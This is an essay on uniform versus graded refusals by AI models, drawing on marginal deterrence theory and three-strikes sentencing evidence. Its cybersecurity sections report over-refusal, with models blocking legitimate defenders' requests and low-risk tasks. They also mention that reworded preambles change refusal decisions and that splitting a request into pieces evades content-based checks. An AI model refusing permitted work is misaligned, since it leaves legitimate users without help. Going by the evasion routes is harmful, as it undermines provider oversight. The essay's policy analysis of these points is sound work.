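# Marginal deterrence and the costs of uniform refusal in AI models

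## Refusals and the models a refused user can turn to

A refusal occurs when an AI model, or the company that provides it, declines to give the help a user has requested. Providers use refusals to keep their models from assisting with crimes, weapons and attacks on computer systems. Most debate about refusals concerns the risks of helping a dangerous person and of turning away a harmless one. It leaves out what users do after a refusal, particularly when a model refuses mild requests as firmly as severe ones.

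A refused user can download another model, and some of these are nearly as capable as the best commercial ones and refuse almost nothing. A person who switches to such a model over a mild request then also has a tool for severe ones, and the company that refused can no longer see what they do. Writers on criminal punishment discuss a similar problem under the name marginal deterrence, which is the effect of a schedule of penalties on which offence an undeterred person chooses. The comparison holds only in part, because a refusal is not a punishment and many people who are refused have done nothing wrong.

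### Who refuses, and whom

Developers train models to decline some requests. OpenAI's written rules (2025) require its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that keeps to a harmless level of detail. A provider can also run a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and can cut off an answer or hand the conversation to a weaker model. The provider can suspend a user's account or reserve some abilities for users who have verified their identity.

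In cybersecurity, nearly all refusals come from filters. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 known software weaknesses, with three separate tasks for each: find and explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and build a working attack on it. The seven closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, refused 5,614 times, and 5,586 of those refusals (99.5%) came from a provider's filter or a switch to a weaker model. This does not show that the models would have helped without the filters, because a filter that acts first hides the model's own decision. On OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 863 of the 865 refusals came immediately. Other filters acted late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens (fragments of words) on average before a refusal. In twelve cases, Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working demonstration or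 attack when the run was stopped.

Filters also cause false refusals, which are refusals of harmless or legitimate requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests Anthropic had come to see most of the blocked requests as safe enough to answer.

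False refusals are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask about the same things in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who said they had authorisation more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%).

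Those models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but a stated purpose is still a poor guide to whether a request is safe. When Saebo and colleagues added a plausible purpose to their requests, such as a security test for a client, three of five models hardly changed. Of the other two, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer of the safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra helped with more of the risky ones.

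Providers have good reason to discount what users say about themselves, because anyone can make the same claims. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a provider generally cannot deduce intent from the request alone. They show that three leading models refused a request under one preamble and carried out identical actions under another. They propose that providers instead judge the technical content by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much skill it takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This makes decisions more consistent, but Linder and colleagues concede that it does not catch an attacker who splits the work into many innocent-looking pieces. It also cannot reveal who is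 making the request.

### A ladder of three requests

The argument is easier to follow with fixed examples. Suppose that an intruder has broken into a company's computers and left behind an attack log, a record of the commands they ran. Three requests, in rising order:

1. Explain one command. The user copies a single line from the log and asks what it does.
2. Analyse the whole log. The user hands over the full record of live attack commands and asks what the intruder did and what needs repair.
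3. Write an attack tool. The user asks for software to break into a company that they name.

These requests differ in severity, which is the harm to expect if the model helps, given how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. The order follows the scale Linder and colleagues use, from answers that contribute almost nothing to an attack up to answers that carry out nearly all of it.

Explaining one command is ordinary teaching. Supplying the attack tool comes close to completing a crime, unless the user is a tester with the company's permission, which a tester can usually prove. Analyzing the whole log is harder to judge, because a defender in the middle of an incident needs this help, but the log is full of the material that filters are meant to catch. The 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused no log analysis, but hosted models did refuse defensive work to the AI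 company Hugging Face after an intrusion in July 2026. Experts also find the middle of the range hard to grade. When security experts rated the demonstrations in *CyberDualEval* on a four-level risk scale, two experts chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request was low or high risk.

A provider practises uniform refusal when it refuses all three requests at about the same rate and in the same way. Under a graded response, restrictions increase with severity, from full help with the one command, through partial help, to refusal of the attack tool and sanctions on the account. The refusal gradient measures this difference as the rise in the refusal rate from mild to severe requests on the same subject.

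In practice, a model's refusal rate can rise sharply between some levels of risk and stay the same between others. Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused every request to build an attack and every request to demonstrate a flaw, including 157 demonstrations that the experts had rated as lower risk. But one of the five, GPT-6 Astra, refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. The five models refused between 28% and 62% of all the safe requests.

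### What a provider can see and stop

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, filters, user bans and the power to withdraw the model as things a developer gives up by releasing the weights. It describes the loss as permanent because copies keep circulating. An unrestricted model is an open-weight model, or a service built on one, from which someone has removed the trained refusals. Removing them is often easy for anyone who has the weights.

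| Where the user's request goes | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, which also knows the account | The provider, by filter, suspension or withdrawal of the model |
| Open-weight model on a company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company, though the user can take the same model elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Nobody but the user | Nobody; only the trained refusals remain |
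| Unrestricted model | Nobody, or the operator of the service | Nobody, or an operator who has chosen to offer a model without refusals |

The second row of the table matters in practice because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. All ten refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded for the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the host's filter.

The last two rows differ less than their definitions suggest. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, refused none of the 1,290 tasks in *CyberDualEval* as released, so a user with a cybersecurity request had no refusal behavior to remove. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also judged that the model lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse. They write for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the refusal counts are consistent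 with their judgment.

### How far open-weight models trail, and what they cost

The switching cost of leaving a hosted model is everything a user gives up in money, effort, skill and quality to use another one. The loss of quality has become small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had private models at that level earlier, but a refused user could not have turned to those.

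Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. In July, AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both cyber estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

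How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on the task and the test. The Decoder reported that the earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber work in a joint British and American evaluation, even though its safeguards blocked none of that work. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag about four months longer on benchmarks with private questions than on public ones. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

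Money is hardly an obstacle for a refused user. AISI put the list-price cost of one long simulated attack on a corporate network at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Serious attacks cost more but are still affordable. *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's findings, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The page also includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

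A lag of some months matters much more for some of the three requests than for others. Models from years ago could explain a single command, so a user who leaves over that refusal loses nothing in quality. The best hosted model may be able to build an attack tool for use on a well-defended company when an open-weight model can't, and in that case the lag still gives the company some protection. Users who switch models lose the least quality on the requests where refusal prevents the least harm.

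### Giving up, going elsewhere, asking for worse

A refused user may give up on the model. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase the request, add context or do the work by hand, whereas an automated agent doing the same job may fail silently and leave the system exposed. The provider wants a user who asked for an attack tool to give up, but when a user who asked for an explanation of one command gives up, they lose some help without making anyone safer.

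Other users take the same request to another model. This is displacement, in which an activity moves to another supplier, place or method after someone restricts it. An analyst who has an open-weight model read the whole log does no more harm than if the hosted model had read it. But because of the refusal, the analyst loses some time and the hosted model's provider can no longer see the work.

The concern behind marginal deterrence is that a refused user will switch to another model and then ask for something worse. This depends on opportunistic users, who would make a severe request if it were easy but would not switch models just to make it. Suppose such a user is refused help with the log and sets up an unrestricted model. Getting the attack tool then takes only one more request, which that model will not refuse. The concern does not apply to committed attackers, who already had enough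 reason to switch, or to defenders who have no wish to attack anyone.

Evidence about refusals often doesn't show what refused users do next. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, the user escalated or stopped interacting. The escalation happened within the same conversation, with the same model. A user who stops may have given up or left for a competitor, and the provider's logs look the same either way. Download counts for open-weight models measure how many people obtain them, but not which of those people had been refused elsewhere or what they asked for next. To show that refusals lead people to make more harmful requests, a researcher would have to follow the same users from one model to the other and estimate what they would have asked for had the first model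 helped.

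## Why penalties should rise with harm: the theory of marginal deterrence

The theory of marginal deterrence starts from the observation that some people will break the law under any penalties a state can realistically impose, but the penalties still affect which law they break. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber does not face a harsher sentence for killing a witness. Penalties that rise with harm give such people a reason to choose the lesser offence. Economists have spent decades identifying the exceptions to this argument.

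### Beccaria and Bentham

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian writer Cesare Beccaria argued that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry equal punishment, nothing deters people from committing the greater one whenever it brings a greater advantage. In a modern translation of the chapter, *The proportion between crimes and punishments* (2012), he writes that the obstacles to a crime should grow with both the harm it does and the temptation to commit it.

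The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the maxim of proportion was too vague, and in *The Rationale of Punishment* he called it "more oracular than instructive" until someone explained what the proportion was. He gave a more exact rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Where a person could commit either of two offences, the punishment for the worse one must be large enough to make them prefer the other. The gap between the two punishments therefore has to outweigh whatever extra the offender expects to gain from the worse offence.

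English courts of the time often imposed the same penalty for lesser and more serious crimes. Bodleian Libraries' *Executions in Oxford* (2016) describes a newspaper's list of 44 men put to death in the city between 1778 and 1888, for crimes that ranged from murder to sheep-stealing. Sentences like these gave rise to the proverb that a thief may as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb. A thief who would already hang for stealing a lamb faces no extra punishment for stealing a sheep instead.

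### Stigler's case against maximum penalties

After Bentham, economists largely left the subject alone until Gary Becker published an influential article in 1968. His approach led to the awkward conclusion that every offence, considered on its own, should carry the maximum penalty. Offenders respond to the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, which makes the expected fine $1,000. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected value, so it deters equally well (as long as people don't mind the extra risk) and requires less spending on police. The state can keep saving money by raising the fine and lowering the chance of detection until the fine reaches the most an offender can pay.

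Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, explained why the law should not punish minor and serious crimes equally severely. Becker had limited punishments by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, but Stigler doubted that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. He focused instead on how offenders choose between crimes. A heavier punishment makes an offence less attractive, but its effect also depends on the punishments for other offences. If the state executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, it does nothing to discourage an attacker from going on to murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000".

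Stigler turned this into a condition on the whole schedule of penalties. Let Q be the money value of a crime to the criminal, S the number of such crimes committed in a year, p the fraction that succeed, and F the punishment when one fails. Marginal deterrence then requires, at every value of Q:

d(pSQ)/dQ ≤ d[(1 − p)SF]/dQ

The left side is how fast the criminal's expected takings grow as the crimes get larger, and the right side is how fast the expected punishment grows. If larger thefts add $800 to a thief's expected takings, they must also add at least $800 worth of expected punishment, or the thief does better by stealing more.

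Law enforcement and private precautions also help deter larger crimes. Stigler points out that the state hunts more persistently for people who commit large crimes, and that the owners of large fortunes pay for guards and keep their wealth in forms that are hard to steal. Both make a large theft more likely to fail, so public penalties for theft can rise more slowly than the amount stolen.

Stigler also remarked that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces how much more punishment offenders can expect than everyone else. Suppose an inspector checks one driver in ten and the fine for an offence is $1,000. If the inspector makes no mistakes, offending adds $100 to a driver's expected fine. If the inspector wrongly clears 10% of the guilty drivers checked and wrongly fines 20% of the innocent ones, a guilty driver expects to pay $90 and an innocent driver $20, so offending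 adds only $70. In a later dictionary article, *law, public enforcement of* (2008), Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken convictions discourage useful activities. In this example, some innocent drivers will stop driving.

### What graded penalties cost

Lowering the penalty for a mild offence gives the worst offenders a reason to do less harm, but it also makes the mild offence more attractive to people who would otherwise obey the law.

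In this example, a mild act causes 2 units of harm and a severe act causes 20. Persons A and B would each gain 3 units from the mild act, but A would gain 5 from the severe act and B only 3.5. Each person subtracts the expected penalty for each act from its gain and picks the act that leaves more, or neither if both would leave a loss.

Under a flat expected penalty of 4, B would lose by either act, so B commits neither. A would lose 1 from the mild act but gain 1 from the severe act, so A commits the severe act and the total harm is 20. If the expected penalty is instead 1 for the mild act and 4.5 for the severe act, A nets 2 from the mild act and 0.5 from the severe one, so A chooses the mild act. B also nets 2 from the mild act and commits it. The number of offenders rises from one to two, but the total harm falls from 20 to 4.

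With ten people like B for each person like A, the result reverses. The flat penalty still produces harm of 20, all of it from A. The graded penalties produce eleven mild acts, with a total harm of 22. The two schedules produce equal harm when there are nine people like B for each person like A.

| Expected penalty: mild act, severe act | A's choice | B's choice | Harm with one A and one B | Harm with one A and ten Bs |
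|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | Severe act | Neither | 20 | 20 |
| 2.75, 4.5 | Severe act | Mild act | 22 | 40 |
| 1, 4.5 | Mild act | Mild act | 4 | 22 |

The middle row, a compromise between the other two, does worst in both columns. A gains 2 more from the severe act than from the mild one, so A will switch only if the penalties differ by more than 2. Here they differ by 1.75, so A still commits the severe act, and the penalty for the mild act is low enough to draw in B. Halving the successful schedule, to 0.5 and 2.25, fails in the same way. The severe penalty is still four and a half times the mild one, but the gap is now only 1.75, so A returns to the severe act. Stigler had warned that doubling or halving a well-chosen schedule would distort it.

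A penalty above 5 for the severe act would deter A from it altogether. Where the state can impose one, a high flat penalty works well and there is no dilemma. The dilemma arises when something limits the expected penalty, for example because the police catch few offenders and nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. If the most the state can impose is 4.5, the penalty for the mild act has to be below 2.5 to make A prefer it to the severe act, and above 3 to deter B. No penalty does both, so the state must choose which of them to influence.

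The comparison also depends on excluding the offenders' own gains, which many economic models count. Each mild act in the example brings the offender a gain of 3 and does harm of 2, so if gains count, B's offence is a net benefit and the graded schedule is better however many people like B there are. Few people would want to count a thief's gain, but it is more reasonable to count the gain of a driver who breaks the speed limit to reach a hospital. Anyone who applies the theory has to decide whether the people drawn into the mild act are doing something worthwhile.

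In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) found the same trade-off in a model where the enforcement agency has a fixed staff. When many people offend, the staff cannot investigate them all, so each offender runs a smaller risk and offending becomes more attractive. The same population can therefore settle into either no crime or severe crime. During a crime wave, some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always does more good than harm, because the people it draws to moderate offences would otherwise have committed severe ones. When crime is low, it often does more harm than good, because the people it draws in would otherwise have committed no crime. The right penalties therefore depend on what people would otherwise do, which is harder to observe than the offences themselves.

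### General and specific enforcement

Steven Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) examines how the best penalties change when people can choose between offences. It reaches two different conclusions, depending on how the state catches people.

He first assumed that a general level of enforcement sets the same chance of capture for every act. A police officer on patrol, for instance, may come across many kinds of offence. Sanctions may then need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among several harmful acts than when each person has only one to consider.

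The earlier example can show why, with the same harms of 2 and 20 and the same limit of 4.5 on the expected penalty for the severe act. This time the total includes the offenders' gains, as it does in this branch of economics. If each person could commit only one kind of act, the best expected penalty for the mild act would be 2, because people would then commit it only when their gain exceeded the harm.

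Person C can choose between the two acts, and would gain 1.9 from the mild one and 4.8 from the severe one. With penalties of 2 and 4.5, C would lose 0.1 by the mild act and keep 0.3 from the severe one, so C commits the severe act. Cutting the mild penalty to 1.5 lets C keep 0.4 from the mild act, so C switches to it, and the harm C does drops from 20 to 2. The cut also leads person D, who gains 1.9 from the mild act and has no interest in the severe one, to commit the mild act. But D's gain almost covers the harm, so each person like D adds a net harm of only 0.1, and about 150 of them would be needed to cancel the net benefit of moving C. Setting the mild penalty slightly below the harm is therefore worthwhile, because the people it draws in do little net harm compared with the harm avoided when people like C switch.

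Shavell's other result is that the best sanctions for different acts are equal when the state can direct its enforcement effort at each act separately. The expected penalty can still rise with harm, because the chance of being caught can differ between acts. Suppose the largest possible fine is 50. If a general patrol catches 9% of all offenders, a fine of 50 gives the severe act an expected penalty of 4.5. To bring the expected penalty for the mild act down to 1, the state must lower the fine for that act to about 11. With a separate squad for each act, the state can keep both fines at 50 and produce the same expected penalties by catching 9% of severe offenders and only 2% of mild ones. It also saves money on the squad that looks for mild offenders. Becker's argument for maximum fines applies again, because cutting the effort spent on mild acts no longer weakens the effort against severe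 ones.

The expected penalty can therefore rise with harm under either kind of enforcement. General enforcement requires larger sanctions for more harmful acts, while specific enforcement can instead raise the chance of capture for those acts. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of kidnapping, where the police can discourage kidnappers from killing their victims by putting more resources into catching those who do.

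Bond and Hagerty question how much money the specific approach saves. An agency hires its inspectors before it knows how many offences people will commit, so it saves nothing by telling those inspectors to ignore mild cases. In their model, this removes one of the main reasons for preferring equal maximum sanctions and so strengthens the case for graded ones.

### Minor acts and the order of punishments

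In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) studied how an authority should penalise people who choose how far to take a harmful activity. The authority monitors every level of the activity at the same rate but can vary how often it prosecutes and how heavily it punishes. They concluded that it should legalise some range of very minor acts. For other less harmful acts, the expected penalty should increase with harm, but by less than the increase in harm. For more harmful acts, the increase in penalty may be smaller or larger than the increase in harm, depending on the cost of monitoring compared with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

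The case for legalising the smallest acts is clearest when the largest penalty is capped. Punishing a nearly harmless act costs money and prevents almost no harm. It also uses up part of the range between zero and the maximum, which leaves less room to punish worse acts more severely than bad ones. In the example of A and B, the penalty of 1 on the mild act deters neither of them. Abolishing it would leave their choices unchanged and save the cost of prosecuting them. The penalty would be worth keeping only if other people stood to gain less than 1 from the mild act.

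This departs from simple proportion, under which even a small harm earns a small punishment. Polinsky and Shavell give a case where simple proportion works well. If each gallon of waste that a polluter dumps in a lake does $100 of harm, and the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, the polluter faces the right incentive at every step. But this works only if the state can make the expected fine equal the harm at every level. Because enforcement costs money, the state usually keeps the expected fine below the harm for the most harmful acts, and then it has to lower the penalties for less harmful acts too.

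Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, tested the more basic intuition that the worse crime should always carry the heavier punishment, and found that it need not hold. The existence of a more serious crime gives some reason to lower the penalty for a less serious one, but the opposite effect is also possible. When two crimes are substitutes but a person can still commit both, there is no necessary relation between the best punishments for them. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, similarly found that his model in its most general form does not guarantee that acts with greater social harm should receive greater sanctions.

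Friedman and Sjostrom add that even where the expected punishment should rise with harm, the actual sentence need not, unless all the crimes are equally hard to solve. Suppose that the police solve 60% of murders and 10% of burglaries. A 20-year sentence for murder then has an expected length of 12 years. To give burglary an expected sentence of only 3 years, a court would have to impose 30. The burglar would serve longer than the murderer, even though the schedule is properly graded from the offender's point of view. Most people would find that unjust, and deterrence is not the only purpose of a sentence. But the calculation shows that to tell whether a system is graded, we need to know how often each crime is solved as well as the sentence it carries.

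### Substitution between offences

Katyal (1997), in *Deterrence's Difficulty*, argued that the theory described so far is too narrow because it mostly concerns larger and smaller versions of the same wrong. He treats a penalty as a price. When the price of tea goes up, some people buy coffee, and when the penalty for one crime goes up, some people turn to a different crime or to something legal. Marginal deterrence covers cases where a penalty on an offence leads someone to commit a more serious version of it. Katyal's broader category, substitution, covers every other activity the person might take up.

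Katyal's main illustration is that heavier penalties for crack cocaine may have increased the use and sale of heroin. Someone who judged the penalties only by their effect on crack would miss this. He concludes that the benefit of reducing one offence should be discounted by the harm from whatever replaces it. In the earlier example, with ten people like B and one like A, moving from graded penalties to a flat one removes eleven mild acts, with a total harm of 22, and adds one severe act, with a harm of 20. The net benefit is 2, but someone who counted only the mild acts would put it at 22.

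How much people substitute one activity for another depends on how easily one replaces the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Katyal points out that people find replacements they would not normally consider if the price is high enough. Even when railways seemed to have a monopoly on long journeys, a sufficiently expensive ticket would have persuaded passengers to cycle or stay at home. Staying at home corresponds to obeying the law, which is the response ordinary deterrence relies on. A penalty does the most damage when the easiest replacement is more harmful than the activity being punished.

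Some activities go together, like tea and lemons: when the price of tea rises, people buy less of both. If carrying burglary tools usually leads to burglary, a penalty for carrying them also reduces burglaries, and leniency would be a mistake. Whether to go easy on a mild offence therefore depends on whether people commit it instead of the severe one or on the way to it.

Katyal described his article as a preliminary attempt and called for research on how readily people substitute one offence for another. Without estimates of that substitution, legislators can use the theory to identify the quantities that matter, but not to decide which penalties to change.

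### Whether offenders notice

All of these models assume that people know the penalties well enough to compare them. Bentham recognised this difficulty when he returned to his rule about competing offences in a later chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He wrote that the punishment for the greater offence must be "evidently and uniformly greater", not just greater in the eyes of some people. He was objecting to punishments that weigh heavily on one person and hardly at all on another, such as the loss of a kind of property that the offender may not own. Penalties that rise with harm on paper may not rise in practice for someone whom the heavier punishment doesn't hurt.

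Polinsky and Shavell point out that behavior depends on the penalty people expect, and that people may have only a rough idea of the actual penalty. If sentences for robbery run from one month to ten years, and would-be robbers think about the range more than the average, raising the average sentence might change very little. A legislature could space its penalties carefully and see no effect because would-be offenders never noticed. Katyal thinks the law can still affect people who don't know its details, by shaping how blameworthy different acts seem to them.

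Some evidence suggests that the steepness of penalties matters in practice. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) combined data on American prison inmates' sentences with differences between states over 50 years, and found that steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes. States with steeper penalties may differ in other ways that affect crime, so a more direct test would follow offenders through a change in the law, as studies of three-strikes laws have done.

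## What happened when criminal penalties were flattened and online content was banned

In March 1994, a new law in California gave some repeat offenders roughly the same sentence for a minor felony as for a violent one. The law both raised and flattened penalties, so it comes close to testing the theory of marginal deterrence. Economists looked at whether offenders shifted to worse crimes or moved to other states. These effects correspond to the two fears about uniform refusal, that refused users will ask for something worse or take their requests elsewhere. Research on crime prevention and online bans adds evidence about who moves and what they do afterwards.

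### California's three-strikes law

In the mid-1990s, about half of the American states passed "three strikes" laws, which lengthen sentences for people with earlier serious convictions. In most of these states the final offence had to be a serious violent crime, but California's law covered any felony. The first strike had to come from a list of "triggering" offences, from burglary to murder. After that, a second felony of any kind carried double the usual sentence, and a third carried 25 years to life, or triple the usual sentence if that was longer. Someone with two strikes therefore faced little more punishment for a robbery than for a theft.

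Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, studied people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. She compared offenders who had committed the same crimes but faced different penalties because they had committed them in a different order. Burglary was a triggering offence and theft was not, so a theft counted as a strike only if it came after a triggering offence. Someone who committed a theft and then a burglary had one strike, while someone who committed the burglary first had two. After 1994, a new felony put the first person at risk of a doubled sentence and the second at risk of 25 years to life.

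People who begin with the worse crime may differ from people who commit lesser crimes first. Iyengar therefore measured the difference between the two groups before the law and attributed any later change in it to the law. She also used only prior offences from before 1994, because people might have chosen later crimes with the new penalties in mind.

The law appears to have deterred many people. Among offenders facing a second strike, the share who committed another crime within two years of release fell by 9 percentage points, a relative drop of 18% (20% in the paper's abstract). Among those facing a third strike, it fell by 14 points, a relative drop of 28%.

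But the third-strike offenders who did commit another crime were about 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent one. They committed relatively more robberies and rapes and fewer burglaries and thefts. The comparison between robbery and burglary is informative because both take property and both counted as triggering offences, but only robbery uses force. Murder became less common, which also fits the theory, because premeditated murder could still bring a heavier punishment, the death penalty.

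Second-strike offenders who reoffended were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a violent crime, a result that is harder to explain. Doubling every sentence widens the gap between the penalties for mild and severe crimes. Sentences of two and six years, for example, become four and twelve. If offenders cared equally about every year in prison, the wider gap should have pushed them towards milder crimes. Iyengar suggests that each additional year may matter less to an offender as the sentence gets longer. If so, offenders may see little difference between two penalties that are many years apart.

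### Worse choices or a different mix of people

The violent share of crimes can rise even if no one switches to violence. For example, if 50 people would reoffend under the old law, 40 without violence and 10 with it, the violent share is 20%. If the new law stops 20 of the non-violent offenders and none of the violent ones, the share rises to 33%, although the remaining offenders act just as they would have under the old law.

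Iyengar concedes that she cannot fully separate this explanation from real switching. About three-quarters of the fall in crime came from non-violent offenders, as the explanation would predict, but she also offers some evidence of switching. People with no strikes yet became 8 percentage points less likely to commit a triggering offence, so offenders seemed to consider the penalties when choosing crimes. The rise in violence was confined to robbery and rape, and more of the rape cases included a lesser charge of burglary or theft, which suggests that some people who would once have committed only a burglary were also committing violent crimes. She found no such shift in a placebo test that treated 1992 as the year the law changed.

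Even if all of the shift was real, violent crime still fell. Iyengar estimated that the law prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending, while the shift in severity caused by the flattened penalties added 21,000 violent crimes, for a net reduction of 53,000 violent crimes a year. But she judged the law an expensive way to reduce crime because it cost nearly half a billion dollars a year to run.

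Part of the reduction in California came from offenders committing crimes in other states instead. Among people who reoffended, the share who did so outside California rose by 6 percentage points for those facing a second strike and by 8.5 points for those facing a third. They went most often to Nevada, which rarely used its own three-strikes law, and to Arizona, which had none. Iyengar estimates that the law pushed 50,000 crimes into other states. The true number may be higher, because an offence appeared in her data only if the other state had asked California for the person's record.

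### How far longer sentences deter

Researchers disagree about how much the California law deterred crime. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people convicted of a second strikeable offence with people who had stood trial for one but been convicted of a lesser offence. They found that the threat of a third strike reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20%. Their method relies on trial outcomes being partly random. Iyengar objects that the law may have changed those outcomes, because the share of cases that went to a jury rose by almost 10% after it passed. Defendants facing 25 years to life have little to gain from a plea bargain, so more of them may choose a trial.

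Studies of the state as a whole mostly found much smaller effects. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2004), in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, describe two of them. One estimated that the law reduced felonies by between 0 and 2% in the short term, and the other found that crime fell no more in the counties that used the law most than in the rest. The law could still have had a large effect on people with strikes, because people with no strikes also commit many crimes. But such a large effect is harder to reconcile with the wider evidence on sentencing. Roodman (2017), in *The Impacts of Incarceration on Crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies and concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime. He was able to rework the data from eight of them and found significant problems of method in seven. Iyengar's percentages therefore deserve some caution, including the ones that support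 marginal deterrence.

### Did the laws lead to more murders?

A robber who already faces life in prison may gain by killing the only witness. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, looked for this effect in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. They found that the 24 three-strikes laws they studied were associated with 10 to 12% more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29% more in the long run. Other crimes showed no comparable rise and no clear fall.

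Marvell and Moody argue that an increase of that size is plausible even if few criminals ever had this motive, because murder is rare compared with other violent crime. There are only about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so if the law turns one violent crime in a thousand into a murder, the number of murders rises by about 17%.

The long-run figure is a projection, because the data ended three or four years after most of the laws took effect. In the statistical model, each year's homicide rate depends partly on the rates of the previous two years, so an initial increase also raises later rates. In one version, these carry-over effects are 0.42 and 0.24, and the initial increase of 0.10 grows to 0.10 / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.29. In the other, a larger initial increase of 0.12 grows only to about 0.23 because the carry-over is weaker.

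The pattern across states gives better reasons for doubt. California had the harshest law and used it far more than any other state, but it had the smallest increase in homicides. Most other states barely used theirs. Marvell and Moody reply that criminals may fear a law even if prosecutors seldom apply it, and that California's law may have prevented enough other violence to offset the extra murders. Both replies are possible, but together they would let almost any pattern count as support. Killing a witness is also a poor way to avoid arrest, since the police solved 66% of murders in 1997 and only 26% of reported robberies.

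Homicide rates had already risen by 4.4% between 1990 and 1993 in the states that passed the laws, while they had fallen by 2% in the other states. Marvell and Moody allowed for separate trends in each state and still found a jump in homicide when the laws began. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, found a similar rise in cities, of 13 to 14% in the short term. Their later study, of 188 cities up to 2000, also found more homicide and no significant fall in other crimes, but they admit they had limited success in ruling out that rising crime led states to pass the laws. The city studies also don't independently confirm Marvell and Moody's result, because they examine the same laws in the same years. Homicide did rise in three-strikes states relative to the others, but the evidence that flatter penalties caused the rise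 is weak.

### Whether real sentences follow the theory

The study of American prison inmates by Crinò and colleagues mainly tests how states set penalties, though it is sometimes taken as a direct test of marginal deterrence. In theory, a state that can impose a higher maximum penalty has more room to separate bad crimes from worse ones, so its sentences should be longer and rise faster with severity. The version published in 2019 found this pattern. Sentences for the same type of crime were about 19% longer in states with the death penalty. In those states, the gravest offences carried sentences 32 times as long as the mildest, compared with 25 times elsewhere.

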